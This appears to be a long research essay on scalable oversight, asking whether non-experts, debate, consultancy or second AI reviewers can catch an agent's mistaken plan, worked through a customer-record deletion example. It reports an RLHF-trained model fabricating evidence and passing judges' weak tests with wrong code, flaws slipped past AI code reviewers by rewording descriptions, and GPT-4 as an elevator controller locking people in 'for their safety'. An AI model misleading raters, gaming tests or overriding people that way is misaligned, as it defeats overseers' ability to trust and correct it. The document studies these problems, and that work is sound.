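*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) suggests a simpler explanation for the MMLU result. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. They could then score higher than either they or the model would alone, without spotting any of the model's errors on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

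In the original transcripts, according to the version published at the AAAI conference in 2026, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on MMLU questions they got right and 5.6 on those they got wrong. They did best when they sent none. The pattern also appeared in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. This fits the idea that much of the success came from what people already knew, but it doesn't prove that questioning the model was useless, because people presumably ask more about hard questions.

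A rough estimate, which neither team made, shows what score this strategy could produce. Suppose that people know the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guess among the four options on the rest. Their unaided score is then k + (1 − k)/4, which equals 57.2% when k is about 43%. If they defer on the other 57% of questions, and the model is right on 57.2% of those, their score is 43% + (57% × 57.2%), or 75.6%, compared with the 75.4% that the real participants scored.

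The estimate matches the participants' result more closely than its assumptions justify. People are sometimes sure of things that are false, and the questions they can't answer are probably harder for the model too, so the strategy might yield less than estimated. It might also yield more, since participants could ask the model to reason step by step. Using the model's best setting instead of its direct answers raises the estimate to 80.4%, which the participants did not reach. They also answered different questions with and without the model, so a difference of several points could be due to chance.

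On QuALITY, the same calculation puts the known share at 31% and the expected score at 72.0%, below the observed 76.8%. The difference is again small enough to be chance, and using the model's best setting would remove it (77.3%). Still, it is more plausible here that people added something, because nobody knows in advance what happens in an unfamiliar story, and looking up a quotation is a real check. Recchia and colleagues also think the strategy would have been of little use on QuALITY, where they found no link between the length of a conversation and its success.

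The formula also shows that the person's advantage over the model alone shrinks as models improve. If *m* is the model's accuracy, the advantage is k + (1 − k)m − m, which simplifies to k(1 − m), the share of answers the person knows multiplied by the model's error rate. For someone who knows 43% of the answers, it falls from 21.5 percentage points when the model is 50% accurate to 4.3 points when the model is 90% accurate.

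| Model's accuracy | Gain over simply deferring |
|---|---|
| 57.2% | 18 points |
| 75% | 11 points |
| 90% | 4 points |
| 99% | 0.4 points |

Even these figures are probably too generous, because a better model's remaining mistakes will tend to be on questions that most people can't answer either. An employee who knows that some customers order through a distributor should use that knowledge when the agent calls them inactive. But this strategy protects the company only when the employee already knows better than the agent, and on technical questions such cases are becoming rarer.

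### Questions that people could not answer alone

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments on topics that participants were unlikely to know. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers selected the questions so that the model was right on exactly three-quarters of them.

In Study 1, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. Their initial answers were right 55% of the time, barely better than tossing a coin. They then questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, with advice drawn from the techniques that Bowman's participants had used. Afterwards they were right 71% of the time, but they would have scored 75% by accepting the answers the model gave when asked directly.

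The model's direct answer was wrong on 192 of the 768 questions, and participants got 72 of those right. But their overall score implies that they also got about 100 questions wrong that the model had answered correctly, so they rejected more good advice than bad.

Supervision also contributed little to 20 of the 72 successes, in which the model gave the correct answer in conversation after giving the wrong one in the researchers' earlier test. In another 40, however, participants drew out contradictions or pieced together the right answer from several lines of questioning. This is encouraging, but the researchers point out that these methods would not work on a model that is wrong but consistent, or one that deceives competently.

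Half of the participants also read two short arguments by the model before the conversation, one for each answer. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. But they were clearly more accurate when the model's direct answer was wrong. The model generally swayed them less. The conversation multiplied the odds they gave to its answer by about 3, compared with about 5 for the others. However, the probabilities they stated at the end were further from the truth on average. When a model is right three times out of four, trusting it more produces better probabilities, even though people then miss more of its mistakes.

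People may not do their best work on four questions at about seven minutes each, so Study 2 was much more demanding. The researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, participants gave a first opinion, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. They knew the model was right "most of the time, but not all of the time". Half of them also received a list of points to look into, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer.

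The list didn't help. People who had it were right 73% of the time, people without it 74%, and GPT-4 alone 75%. Domain experts later judged that, on the questions GPT-4 had got wrong, only 39% of the suggested points were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. The employee should therefore be wary if an agent offers a checklist for verifying its own plan, because the agent may well leave out whatever it failed to consider when planning.

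Participants' research was no better at exposing mistakes. On average, they became more confident in the model's answer after looking into it, even when it was wrong. Offering the second batch of participants a $15 bonus for each correct answer didn't prevent this. Participants' notes help explain why. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct.

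That would be good reasoning if the participant could expect to find the mistake. Suppose a non-expert who researches a wrong answer discovers the problem one time in five, and never finds a problem with a right answer. If the model is right 75% of the time, a search that turns up nothing should raise the probability that its answer is right only to 79%. Likewise, the employee who looks through the shared folder and finds nothing against deleting the accounts should become only slightly more confident that deleting them is right, especially if the finance department keeps its rules somewhere else.

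*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern among 36 people given programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes produced faulty code. Participants readily noticed faults that caused visible failures, but when the faulty code passed the available checks, they often missed the problem and remained highly confident. Some ran only generic checks that could not have revealed the fault, and others had the evidence but misinterpreted it. A misread instruction usually causes no visible failure either; for example, deleting the wrong accounts produces no error message.

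In Study 2, ten extra people did the research without seeing any AI answer. They were right 73% of the time, about the same as everyone else, but their individual scores varied far more. Two did better than all 106 people in the main study, and two did worse than nearly all of them. With only ten people this is no more than a hint, but seeing the model's answer may pull everyone towards the model's own accuracy, which would help poor researchers and hold back good ones.

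The unaided research had some value even though it only matched the model's accuracy. If the model is right 75% of the time, a person working separately is right 73% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will agree on about 62% of questions with two possible answers and be right on 89% of those. When they disagree, each is right about half the time. Knowing where they disagree barely helps a participant who has to choose an answer, but it helps an employee a lot because it shows which readings to take to the manager.

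A 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, summarised by Recchia and colleagues, gives a similarly mixed picture of people working with AI. Across 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023, people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone, although the studies from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear effect. Measured the same way, combinations tended to do worse at making decisions and better at creating content. Adding people usually made the result worse when the AI was better than they were, but the combination tended to beat both when the people were better. On that evidence, an employee's input is more likely to damage the agent's technical judgements than to improve them, while a manager and an agent could do better together at working out what the manager wants.

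### Debate and open consultancy

The freelancers in Study 2 were judging *open consultancy*, in which the model argues for the answer it prefers and a person decides whether to believe it. Most earlier experiments used ordinary consultancy, in which the researchers make the model argue for the wrong answer half the time. On questions with two answers, someone who always believes an ordinary consultant scores 50%, while someone who always believes an open consultant matches the model's own accuracy, which may be high. An agent that proposes a plan for the customer records is much more like an open consultant, so when a research paper reports that a method is "better than consultancy", that need not mean it is better than deferring.

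Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which an oversight method helped human judges outperform open consultancy from a leading model.

*Debate* is the method with the most evidence behind it. Two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a judge picks the winner. The hope is that lies are easier to refute than to tell convincingly, which would give the honest side an advantage even when the judge knows little. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises experiments from 2023 and 2024 in which judges were more accurate with a debate than with an ordinary consultant. Human judges made many of their errors with the consultant because it had obscured the relevant evidence. In a debate, the opponent has a strong incentive to bring that evidence up.

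*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that debate also helped people assess claims about COVID-19. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%, with a consultant who argued unopposed. People whose initial views matched mainstream science did particularly badly when the consultant argued against them. Their accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6%, as the consultant talked many of them out of correct beliefs.

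The largest recent study reaches a similar conclusion, but its numbers require careful interpretation. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) asked 507 people across five experiments about obscure scientific and technological developments. About half began with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic airliners had never existed. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a consultant, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

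The group that read debates started below 50%, so random changes of opinion would have raised its score a little. Its final score of 57.6% is also not far above chance, and the percentages imply a group of about 92 people, which is too few to rule out a true figure of 50%. The COVID-19 study is better evidence in this respect because its judges began well above 50% and still improved.

Debate looks much worse when compared with deference. Carro and colleagues also put their questions to five commercial models that they considered weaker than the debaters. These models were right about 85 to 93% of the time before reading any debate and without instructions to adopt a particular belief. A participant who had copied any one model's answers would almost certainly have done far better than the people who read the debates.

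Debate can still be useful. It is meant to let people supervise a model that may be dishonest, and deferring to a dishonest model could be disastrous however much it knows. But if an agent is honest and just fallible, a debate may replace its good judgement with the judge's worse one. The employee needs some idea of which problem is more likely before choosing between debate and deference.

Two other findings could help a company that wants several people to look at a plan. When Carro and colleagues combined judges' separate verdicts, weighted by confidence, accuracy after the debate was 65.3%. Discussion among the judges did not improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before they talked and 62.2% afterwards. Unlike in some of the other experiments, more confident judges were more often right. Those who were at least 85% confident after the debate were right 75% of the time, compared with 61% for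 all judges, although only about a quarter were that confident.

Replacing the human judges with AI models would be cheaper, but the results were inconsistent. Reading the debates raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. None of these methods will work indefinitely, either. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites work by Engels and colleagues that compared oversight in four games, including debate. Debate held up best, but the overseer's success rate fell in every game as the supervised system grew stronger.

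### When training rewards mistaken approval

A mistaken approval can affect far more than one database when developers use it in training. They usually do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which they train a reward model on people's ratings and then train an AI system to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

Training of this kind can magnify a small shared error. Suppose 55 out of 100 raters believe that "clean up the old records" means deleting them, and the other 45 believe it means archiving them. A model that maximises approval will delete every time, not just 55% of the time, because deletion has the higher expected score. Developers limit how far training can move a model, which weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it. Scattered mistakes by individual raters matter much less than a misunderstanding that most of them share, which could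 easily arise when an everyday phrase has a special meaning in one trade.

Training could also make wrong answers more persuasive. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models on questions about QuALITY stories and on programming problems, using rewards designed to imitate human approval. People then judged answers from before and after the training, with three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

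Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, while accuracy barely improved. In one version of the story task, people accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% afterwards. The trained model made up evidence for its answers or picked out only the parts of the story that supported them. On the programming task, the reward required a program to pass only the two simplest tests, because the human judges also tended to write a few simple tests. The trained model wrote programs that passed the judges' tests but were still wrong.

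These numbers are probably not reliable. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected the bugs, reran one of the experiments, and could not find evidence for the original claims. The other experiments may or may not hold up, but it would be unwise to quote the 65% as a normal effect of RLHF.

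Training can still reward an AI system for misleading raters, as the simulated robot that only appeared to grasp a ball shows. It remains uncertain how often and how strongly ordinary training makes answers misleading. Until someone measures this properly, a company has reason to be careful about using its employees' approvals to train an agent. If the employees mostly defer, the agent will learn much more about which plans get approved than about what managers want.

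### Tasks without an answer key

Nearly all of these experiments used tasks with one right answer, known in advance. Bowman and colleagues list their use of "unambiguous multiple-choice questions" as a limitation of their study. Their participants also found the model less helpful with questions of interpretation than with questions of fact. One said that on more open questions, such as what a story's message was, the model seemed more likely to invent things or rely on weak evidence from the text. Models have improved a lot since 2022, so this complaint may be out of date, but it concerns the part of the experiment most similar to working out what a manager meant.

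One commenter on Cotra's post saw the same gap in 2021 and compared it to writing a contract. A business owner knows roughly what the contract should achieve but doesn't know the law, while the lawyer doesn't know what the owner wants. A successful sandwiching method would get the two to write a contract as good as one by an owner who was also a lawyer. The commenter thought that people had faced this problem for centuries without solving it well. Multiple-choice questions leave out the hard part, working out what the person wants, because the person and the model both know exactly what counts as success.

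Many proposals for scalable oversight rely on dividing the work into smaller parts, but this may not solve the problem. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) points out that these proposals assume one person can judge each part clearly and correctly. When the whole task is a matter of judgement, some of the parts will be too, and experts may disagree about them. An employee can divide the clean-up into twenty steps and check nineteen, but the remaining step, deciding whether anyone will want the accounts back, is as unclear as the original instruction.

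Experiments that use unclear instructions are rare. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, adapted sandwiching to software requests such as "I want to build a recipe-sharing platform". They started from real websites and wrote a detailed list of requirements for each to represent what the user really wanted. The user gave the model only the short request, and the model had to write a full requirements document. The document's score was the share of the hidden requirements it contained.

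Their system turns the request into a tree of small decisions and works through them one at a time. For each, it asks the user to choose between options or rank them, and the user can also answer "don't care" or "don't know". It then summarises what it has learned and uses this to revise the remaining questions. The researchers compared this system with a free-form conversation and with a coding agent that wrote the document without asking anything, which amounts to the user deferring to the AI.

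| Model writing the document | No questions | Free conversation | Structured questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.1% | 50.3% | 67.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.7% | 56.5% | 61.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.4% | 35.9% | 55.4% |

Non-experts did better with structured questions than by deferring for all three models, though only slightly for Claude. For two of the three, free conversation led to worse results than asking nothing. Giving employees a few specific choices about what to keep and for how long could therefore help a lot, whereas just telling them to "discuss the plan with the agent" may achieve little.

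The evidence is still thin. The results in the table come from tests on 37 requests with simulated users, scored by an AI model. The researchers also hired one real non-expert, who worked through ten cases and got closer to the hidden requirements as the questions continued. Both the simulated users and the real one had the requirements in front of them, unlike the shoppers who didn't know what sweater they wanted. Zhou and colleagues warn that their method could also build on an early misunderstanding and settle on the wrong goal.

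Gains of this kind are likely to last longer than the ones on MMLU. The advantage over deferring is still the share of answers the person knows multiplied by the model's error rate. Better models push that error rate towards zero on exam questions, but on questions of purpose they can't push it below what the available evidence allows. In the coding records described earlier, an agent could have inferred only 52% of the useful requirements that users added later. If the manager knows 95% of such requirements and the agent gets only the inferable ones right, asking the manager adds about 46 percentage points, and a more capable agent would not change that figure much.

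The same formula gives a discouraging result for the employee, who knows little about databases and only slightly more about what the manager wants. Even skilful questioning can't get the manager's wishes from an agent that doesn't know them. In Zhou's experiment, the person answering the questions was always the one whose wishes counted, so the experiment doesn't show how well a third party would do.

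A company could test quite cheaply whether non-experts can do better than simply deferring to an AI agent. Managers would write down what they meant by a few dozen real requests and put the notes aside. Employees would then judge the agent's readings of those requests. Some would simply accept each reading, some would question the agent before deciding, and some would form their own view first. The managers' notes would serve as the answer key, provided the managers had made up their minds when they wrote them.

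## What makes a review independent

An employee who can't judge the agent's plan can ask the database administrator or a second AI system to look at it. A second opinion helps only if the reviewer is likely to notice when the agent is wrong. This is less likely if the reviewer has already seen the agent's reading, has had the same training, has learned from the same files, or has something to gain by agreeing.

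### How a second look can fail

Suppose the employee forwards the plan with the message "Can you check this deletion before Friday?" The administrator will probably check whether the command deletes the intended accounts. But by calling the plan a deletion, the employee has already answered the more important question of whether the manager wanted one at all. Recchia and colleagues describe the ideal judge as someone who starts without an opinion and doesn't know which answer the model favours. They suspect that real judges often start by assuming that the model is very competent, since someone is paying them to evaluate it.

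Even the description that comes with a piece of work can mislead a reviewer. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) cites an experiment by Alexopoulos and colleagues on AI systems that review software changes. The experimenters got 32 of 33 real security flaws past these systems by repeatedly refining the descriptions attached to the changes.

A reviewer can also share the agent's blind spots because they had the same training. MINT Research's *Alignment and Control* (2026) describes a small experiment with models trained to be preoccupied with either Italian food or submarines. The experimenters tried to detect these preoccupations with tools that put a model's internal activity into words. They built one tool from an Italian-food model, one from a submarine model and one from an ordinary model. On the Italian-food models, the ordinary tool was right about 65% of the time, the submarine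 tool about 57% and the Italian-food tool about 19%. On the submarine models, the other two tools were right about 70% of the time and the submarine tool about 3%. These were tiny models with artificial quirks, but the result is a good reason not to have a second copy of the agent review the agent's plan.

Human reviewers can also repeat an agent's mistakes when they rely on the same information. If the agent summarises the company's retention policy and leaves out finance's seven-year rule, an administrator who reads only the summary will miss the rule too. A model from another company will make the same mistake as the agent if both rely on the same outdated page in the shared folder.

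Finally, a reviewer may have something to gain from agreeing. An administrator who has to rewrite any plan they reject has a reason to find the agent's plan acceptable. Similarly, participants in Beck and colleagues' experiment rejected fewer figures when they had to type in the correct one. An AI reviewer can have a similar bias if its training rewarded it for agreeing with people. Paying reviewers for each objection would create the opposite bias and many false alarms.

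Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the others. If the employee pastes the agent's plan into a rival company's model, the reviewer has different training but has still seen the agent's answer.

### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose two reviewers each miss 30% of wrong readings. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss the same wrong reading 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3). In practice their misses will often be related, because some instructions mislead almost everyone.

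Let *q* be the chance that each reviewer misses a wrong reading, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. ρ is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same readings. The chance that both miss a wrong reading is q² + ρq(1 − q). If q is 0.3 and ρ is 0.5, that chance is 0.09 + 0.5 × 0.21, or 19.5%.

The second reviewer therefore reduces the share of missed readings by q(1 − q)(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.5 between the two reviewers' misses halves the benefit of adding the second. In the permanent deletion example, where accepting the plan has an expected loss of $5,000, a second reviewer prevents another $1,050 of expected loss if the misses are uncorrelated and $525 if the correlation is 0.5.

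Adding more reviewers may not help much. Suppose that on half of all wrong readings the reviewers all reach the same verdict, perhaps because they rely on the same misleading document, and on the other half they judge separately. Each still misses 30%, and the correlation between any two reviewers' misses is 0.5. Three reviewers will all miss about 16% of wrong readings, ten will all miss about 15%, and adding more will not bring the figure below 15%.

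Sharing the agent's mistakes is even worse. Suppose an instruction has two possible readings, the agent picks the wrong one 10% of the time, and a reviewer working alone picks the wrong one 30% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, the reviewer will make the same mistake in 30% of the cases the agent gets wrong. This rises to 57% with a correlation of 0.2 and to 99% with a correlation of 0.5, at which point the reviewer would catch almost none of the agent's mistakes despite reading 70% of instructions correctly.

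A company that wants to know how good a reviewer is should test the reviewer on readings that the agent got wrong, because the reviewer's overall accuracy could be very misleading.

### Whether models from different companies err differently

Even a reviewing model from another company may have the same weaknesses as the model it reviews. Liu and Gao tested eleven model configurations from four companies on pairs of real functions, one from before a security fix and one from after it, so the researchers knew which version was flawed. The models also received notes from a program that had analysed the code.

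In some runs, the flawed version came with a false assurance that the missing safety check was there, and in others, the repaired version came with a false warning that its check was missing. A model could disprove either claim by reading the code. For example, the false assurance might cite line 12 when line 12 did something else.

DeepSeek's deepseek-chat found 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes about the same operations, but 64% when given false assurances. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the supposedly missing check and found it.

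The researchers then predicted that newer models would show the same pattern and tested seven of them. False assurances had more influence than false alarms on six of the seven. Four found significantly fewer flaws when given false assurances, with drops of 13 to 19 percentage points. The largest drops were in GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which come from different companies.

This shared tendency suggests that an overconfident statement in an agent's plan could mislead several AI reviewers at once, whichever companies made them. It doesn't establish that their errors are correlated, since two models could each miss more flaws without missing the same ones.

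The models seem to have been able to find most of the false assurances but didn't look for them. While auditing, deepseek-chat disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances. When the researchers asked it to check each claim separately, it refuted 79% of the false alarms and 76% of the false assurances. This matters for the customer records because a plan can contain both kinds of statement. An AI reviewer will probably look into an alarm such as "I could not confirm that a backup exists," but an assurance such as "No other system uses these accounts" will do more harm if it is wrong.

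Some reviewers only look independent. Kimi K2.6, the exception among the seven newer models, flagged 79% of functions as flawed even when the notes were true, so neither kind of false note had much room to change its verdicts. A reviewer that objects to everything is hard to mislead but not very useful. Alibaba's qwen-plus also seemed immune to false assurances at first, but on a new set of functions, false assurances reduced the share of flaws it found from 89% to 78%.

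### How well AI systems judge proposals

Whether software has a flaw is a question with a right answer, but judging a plan often means deciding which of two reasonable proposals is better, which is much harder to test. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested this kind of judgment in *TASTE*, using proposals for AI safety research. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and recruited ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in AI safety to score them. From the scores, they selected 92 pairs in which one researcher strongly preferred one proposal to the other, and the models had to predict which proposal that researcher preferred.

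The best model Baig and colleagues tested in August 2026, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' preferences on 60% of pairs. The team estimates that other experienced researchers would match 77%. Every other model's score was within the range that guessing could produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance even though they were among the best models on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each model's score has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

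If a reviewer were this accurate on the customer records, its objections would mean little. Suppose the agent's reading has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the reviewer is right 60% of the time whether the reading is right or wrong. An objection raises that 10% chance to only 14%. An objection from a reviewer who is right 77% of the time raises it to 27%. Judging research proposals is very different from interpreting a manager's email, so these figures only illustrate how weak a 60% reviewer is.

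Some of the models' mistakes had identifiable causes. Reversing the order of the two proposals changed a model's stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much credit to proposals that closely answered the question they were written for, despite instructions not to. When the researchers removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question. An AI reviewer with this bias might prefer the plan that follows the manager's wording most literally, even when another serves the manager's purpose better. The employee should at least present the plans in both orders and ignore the verdict if it changes.

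There are reasons not to dismiss AI reviewers on this evidence. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and noted that Fable 5 used little text and no web search. The models may do better with more time and information, since Fable 5 scored 48% at its lowest effort setting and 60% at its highest. It also scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions.

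The human figure is also less reliable than it seems. It measures agreement between researchers, and nobody carried out the proposed research to see which proposals were good. Before discussion, researchers agreed only 53% of the time with colleagues who had scored the same proposals. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Among judgements that researchers said they were very confident in, agreement with people outside the pair was 59% before discussion and 68% after. Across all judgements, it was 49% after discussion, slightly lower than before. Discussion therefore seems to have helped only where people ended up confident, and the 68% comes from only 65 comparisons.

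Two employees who disagree about the agent's plan may still learn something by talking, since some of the disagreements between researchers happened because one had misread the text. But each should write down their own reading first, or the discussion may spread one person's mistake.

### Measuring disagreement with a panel of models

Using several AI reviewers can also reveal whether an instruction is unclear. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this for the written principles that some developers use to train AI models. A principle such as "minimize harm" might cover only physical injury, or hurt feelings as well. In a conversation the paper describes, GPT-4 played an elevator controller that had to follow Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics. It had heard that the city was under lockdown because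 of a deadly virus, so it locked a couple in the elevator for their own safety.

He et al. gave five models from three companies a rule and a real conversation from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. Each model judged whether the chatbot's response complied with the rule. The researchers measured disagreement using *entropy*, which is higher when the answers are more evenly split. If a share *p* of the models judge that the response complies, the entropy in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

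| Verdicts of five models | Entropy |
|---|---|
| 5–0 | 0 bits |
| 4–1 | 0.72 bits |
| 3–2 | 0.97 bits |

The researchers tested 56 rules adapted from a constitution that Anthropic published in 2023. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the rest in more than half the conversations. For a rule about showing "a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of conversations.

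They then tried two ways to reduce the disagreement. The first was to tell every model how to interpret the rule. They wrote 12 interpretive methods based on those that American judges use, including a narrow method that keeps close to the text and a broad one that follows the rule's purpose. For the five rules that caused the most disagreement, they had the panel judge 5,000 conversations with each method and with none. For all five rules, disagreement was highest or nearly highest when the models had no method. Many methods reduced disagreement over a rule about not making assumptions about the user, but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

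The paper suggests that restricting reviewers to fewer methods can never increase entropy, but that isn't true. If nine of ten reviewers agree, the entropy is 0.47 bits. If a restriction leaves only the dissenter and one of the nine, the entropy rises to 1 bit. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the approach than the theory is.

The other approach was to rewrite the rule. Qwen2.5-32B applied the rule under each of the 12 methods, giving 12 verdicts per conversation. The researchers collected conversations whose verdicts had an entropy of at least 0.9 bits, meaning that at least four of the 12 differed from the rest. A smaller model read a few of these conversations and proposed ten new versions of the rule. The researchers kept the version with the lowest average entropy on a set of difficult conversations and repeated the process for up to ten rounds, stopping when the improvement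 was very small. They also trained a model to write revisions, rewarding it for reducing disagreement and for changing few characters.

On 5,000 new conversations, the best revisions reduced the average entropy of five rules from 0.27–0.41 bits to 0.02–0.10 bits. For example, changing "Minimize long-term risks for humanity" to "prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" reduced that rule's entropy from 0.34 to 0.02 bits.

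A company could use only the first step. If it gives the manager's sentence to five models and gets three answers of "archive" and two of "delete", the employee learns with little effort that the instruction is unclear.

### Why agreement doesn't show that a reading is right

Agreement among the panel is much weaker evidence than disagreement. He and colleagues say their method doesn't guarantee that a revised rule matches what its author intended, and one of their revisions shows why. The original rule required responses to "discourage and oppose" torture and other cruel treatment, while the revised rule requires only that they not "promote or condone" it. A response that never mentions torture satisfies the revised rule but arguably not the original. The models agree more about the revised rule partly because it requires less.

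The researchers asked seven people to check whether the revisions changed the rules' meaning, and kept only revisions that most of them thought did not change it substantially. That is a sensible safeguard, but the person who wrote a rule is better placed to judge. Similarly, rewriting "clean up the old customer records" as "permanently delete all customer records older than three years" would remove nearly all the disagreement among reviewers, even if the manager wanted the records archived.

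Models can also agree because they share a tendency. He and colleagues took conversations where the narrow and broad methods gave opposite verdicts, and checked which verdict each of five models gave without instructions about method. All five leaned towards the broad reading on average, though most favored the narrow one for a few rules. If five models all read "clean up" broadly enough to include deletion, their agreement may reflect that shared tendency more than what the manager meant.

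The earlier arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose an instruction has two possible readings, each reviewer picks the right one 70% of the time, and correlated reviewers share a single verdict half the time, as before.

| Reviewers who all agree | Chance they are right if errors are unrelated | Chance they are right if errors correlate at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 2 | 84% | 75% |
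| 5 | 99% | 74% |

Five matching verdicts are nearly conclusive if the reviewers' errors are unrelated, but no more convincing than two if the errors have a correlation of 0.5, because the reviewers are then probably repeating one shared verdict. The employee can't tell from the verdicts alone which case applies, and needs to know where the reviewers got their information.

### Review procedures and their measured effects

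The simplest way to make a review more independent is to have the reviewer commit to an answer before seeing the agent's. Liu and Gao cite work by Buçinca and colleagues, who found that people relied less on wrong AI advice when they had to decide first. In Liu and Gao's own test, deepseek-chat audited the code before seeing the notes and then reconsidered, but it found only five percentage points more of the flaws that false assurances had been hiding. Still, this was the only procedure that made true notes clearly useful, raising accuracy by five points. Answering first may therefore help a reviewer use good information without protecting them much from bad information. It should help more if the reviewer writes the answer down and has to explain any change.

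In a stricter version, the administrator would receive the manager's instruction and access to the original files, but not the agent's plan, summary or reasons. In related work that Liu and Gao cite, hiding comments that nobody could verify protected AI code reviewers better than telling them to distrust the comments. But withholding information can also make reviewers miss flaws. When Liu and Gao removed all assurances from the notes, including true ones, deepseek-chat found 10 percentage points fewer flaws than it did with the full set of true notes. So it makes sense for the administrator to see the plan, but only after writing down their own reading.

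Reading the case for a rival interpretation might help if the agent's plan is persuasive. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, participants who read arguments for both answers did better when the model was wrong, but not significantly better overall. The benefit is therefore greatest when a mistake would be serious, as with the deletion. Ideally, someone other than the agent would write the case for archiving, since the agent may not know that the sales team plans to phone lapsed customers.

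The employee could also ask the agent to list its assumptions. This gives the reviewer something specific to check, but it can make the review less accurate. In a preliminary test on 30 pairs of functions, Liu and Gao found that deepseek-chat judged both versions correctly in 10 pairs without notes and in 11 with them. When they presented the notes as a checklist, it judged only five or six pairs correctly, because finishing the list made it more likely to declare the code safe.

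The most effective procedure was to check the tool's claims one at a time, in a separate step, before making the overall judgement. The table shows how much each procedure increased the share of flaws that deepseek-chat found when the notes contained false assurances.

| Procedure | First result | Result on new code |
|---|---|---|
| Describe assurances as claims to verify | +18 points | +8 points, could be chance |
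| Tell the model to quote the code before relying on a note | +11 points, could be chance | Not tested |
| Judge before seeing the notes | +5 points, could be chance | Not tested |
| Check each claim separately and remove the false ones | +6 points, could be chance | Not tested |
| Check each claim separately and show which ones are false | +13 points | +12 points |

The first two results come from a different set of functions than the other three, so small differences between the two groups mean little. The separate check also helped qwen-plus less, by six points, which could be chance. Still, a procedure that produced a similar gain on new code deserves more confidence than one whose larger initial gain shrank. Printing the cited line of code next to a note had no effect on false assurances, even when the line plainly contradicted the note, so someone has to be told to compare the two.

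These tests used models and code, so people reviewing plans may respond differently, but they can easily apply the lesson. The administrator should check the claim "no other system uses these accounts" as a separate task, by searching for systems that use them, rather than just keeping the claim in mind while reading the plan.

### The cheapest adequate check for the customer records

If the agent plans only to archive the accounts, even a free review can cost more than it saves. Suppose a colleague reads the manager's sentence without seeing the plan and guesses the right meaning 70% of the time. The colleague would object to 70% of wrong readings, but also to 30% of right ones. On the earlier figures, objecting to wrong readings saves $35 per plan, while objecting to right ones costs $54.

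Permanent deletion needs a better check, and the easiest is for the employee to message the manager without revealing what the agent has chosen. The employee could write, "Which customer accounts count as old? Should we archive them, delete them permanently or merge the duplicates? Does anyone, such as finance or sales, need us to keep them?" Sending "The agent wants to delete the old accounts, is that OK?" would take just as much effort, but it would encourage the manager to approve the agent's reading without forming their own.

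The options are in alphabetical order, so their order doesn't reveal which one the agent prefers. The last question covers a constraint that the manager may have forgotten to mention and that neither the agent nor another AI reviewer is likely to raise. If the manager chooses deletion, the administrator should test the plan's two most important technical claims separately, by restoring a few accounts from the backup and searching for invoices that refer to the accounts. The manager may find three questions more annoying than one, but can't answer them with a simple approval.
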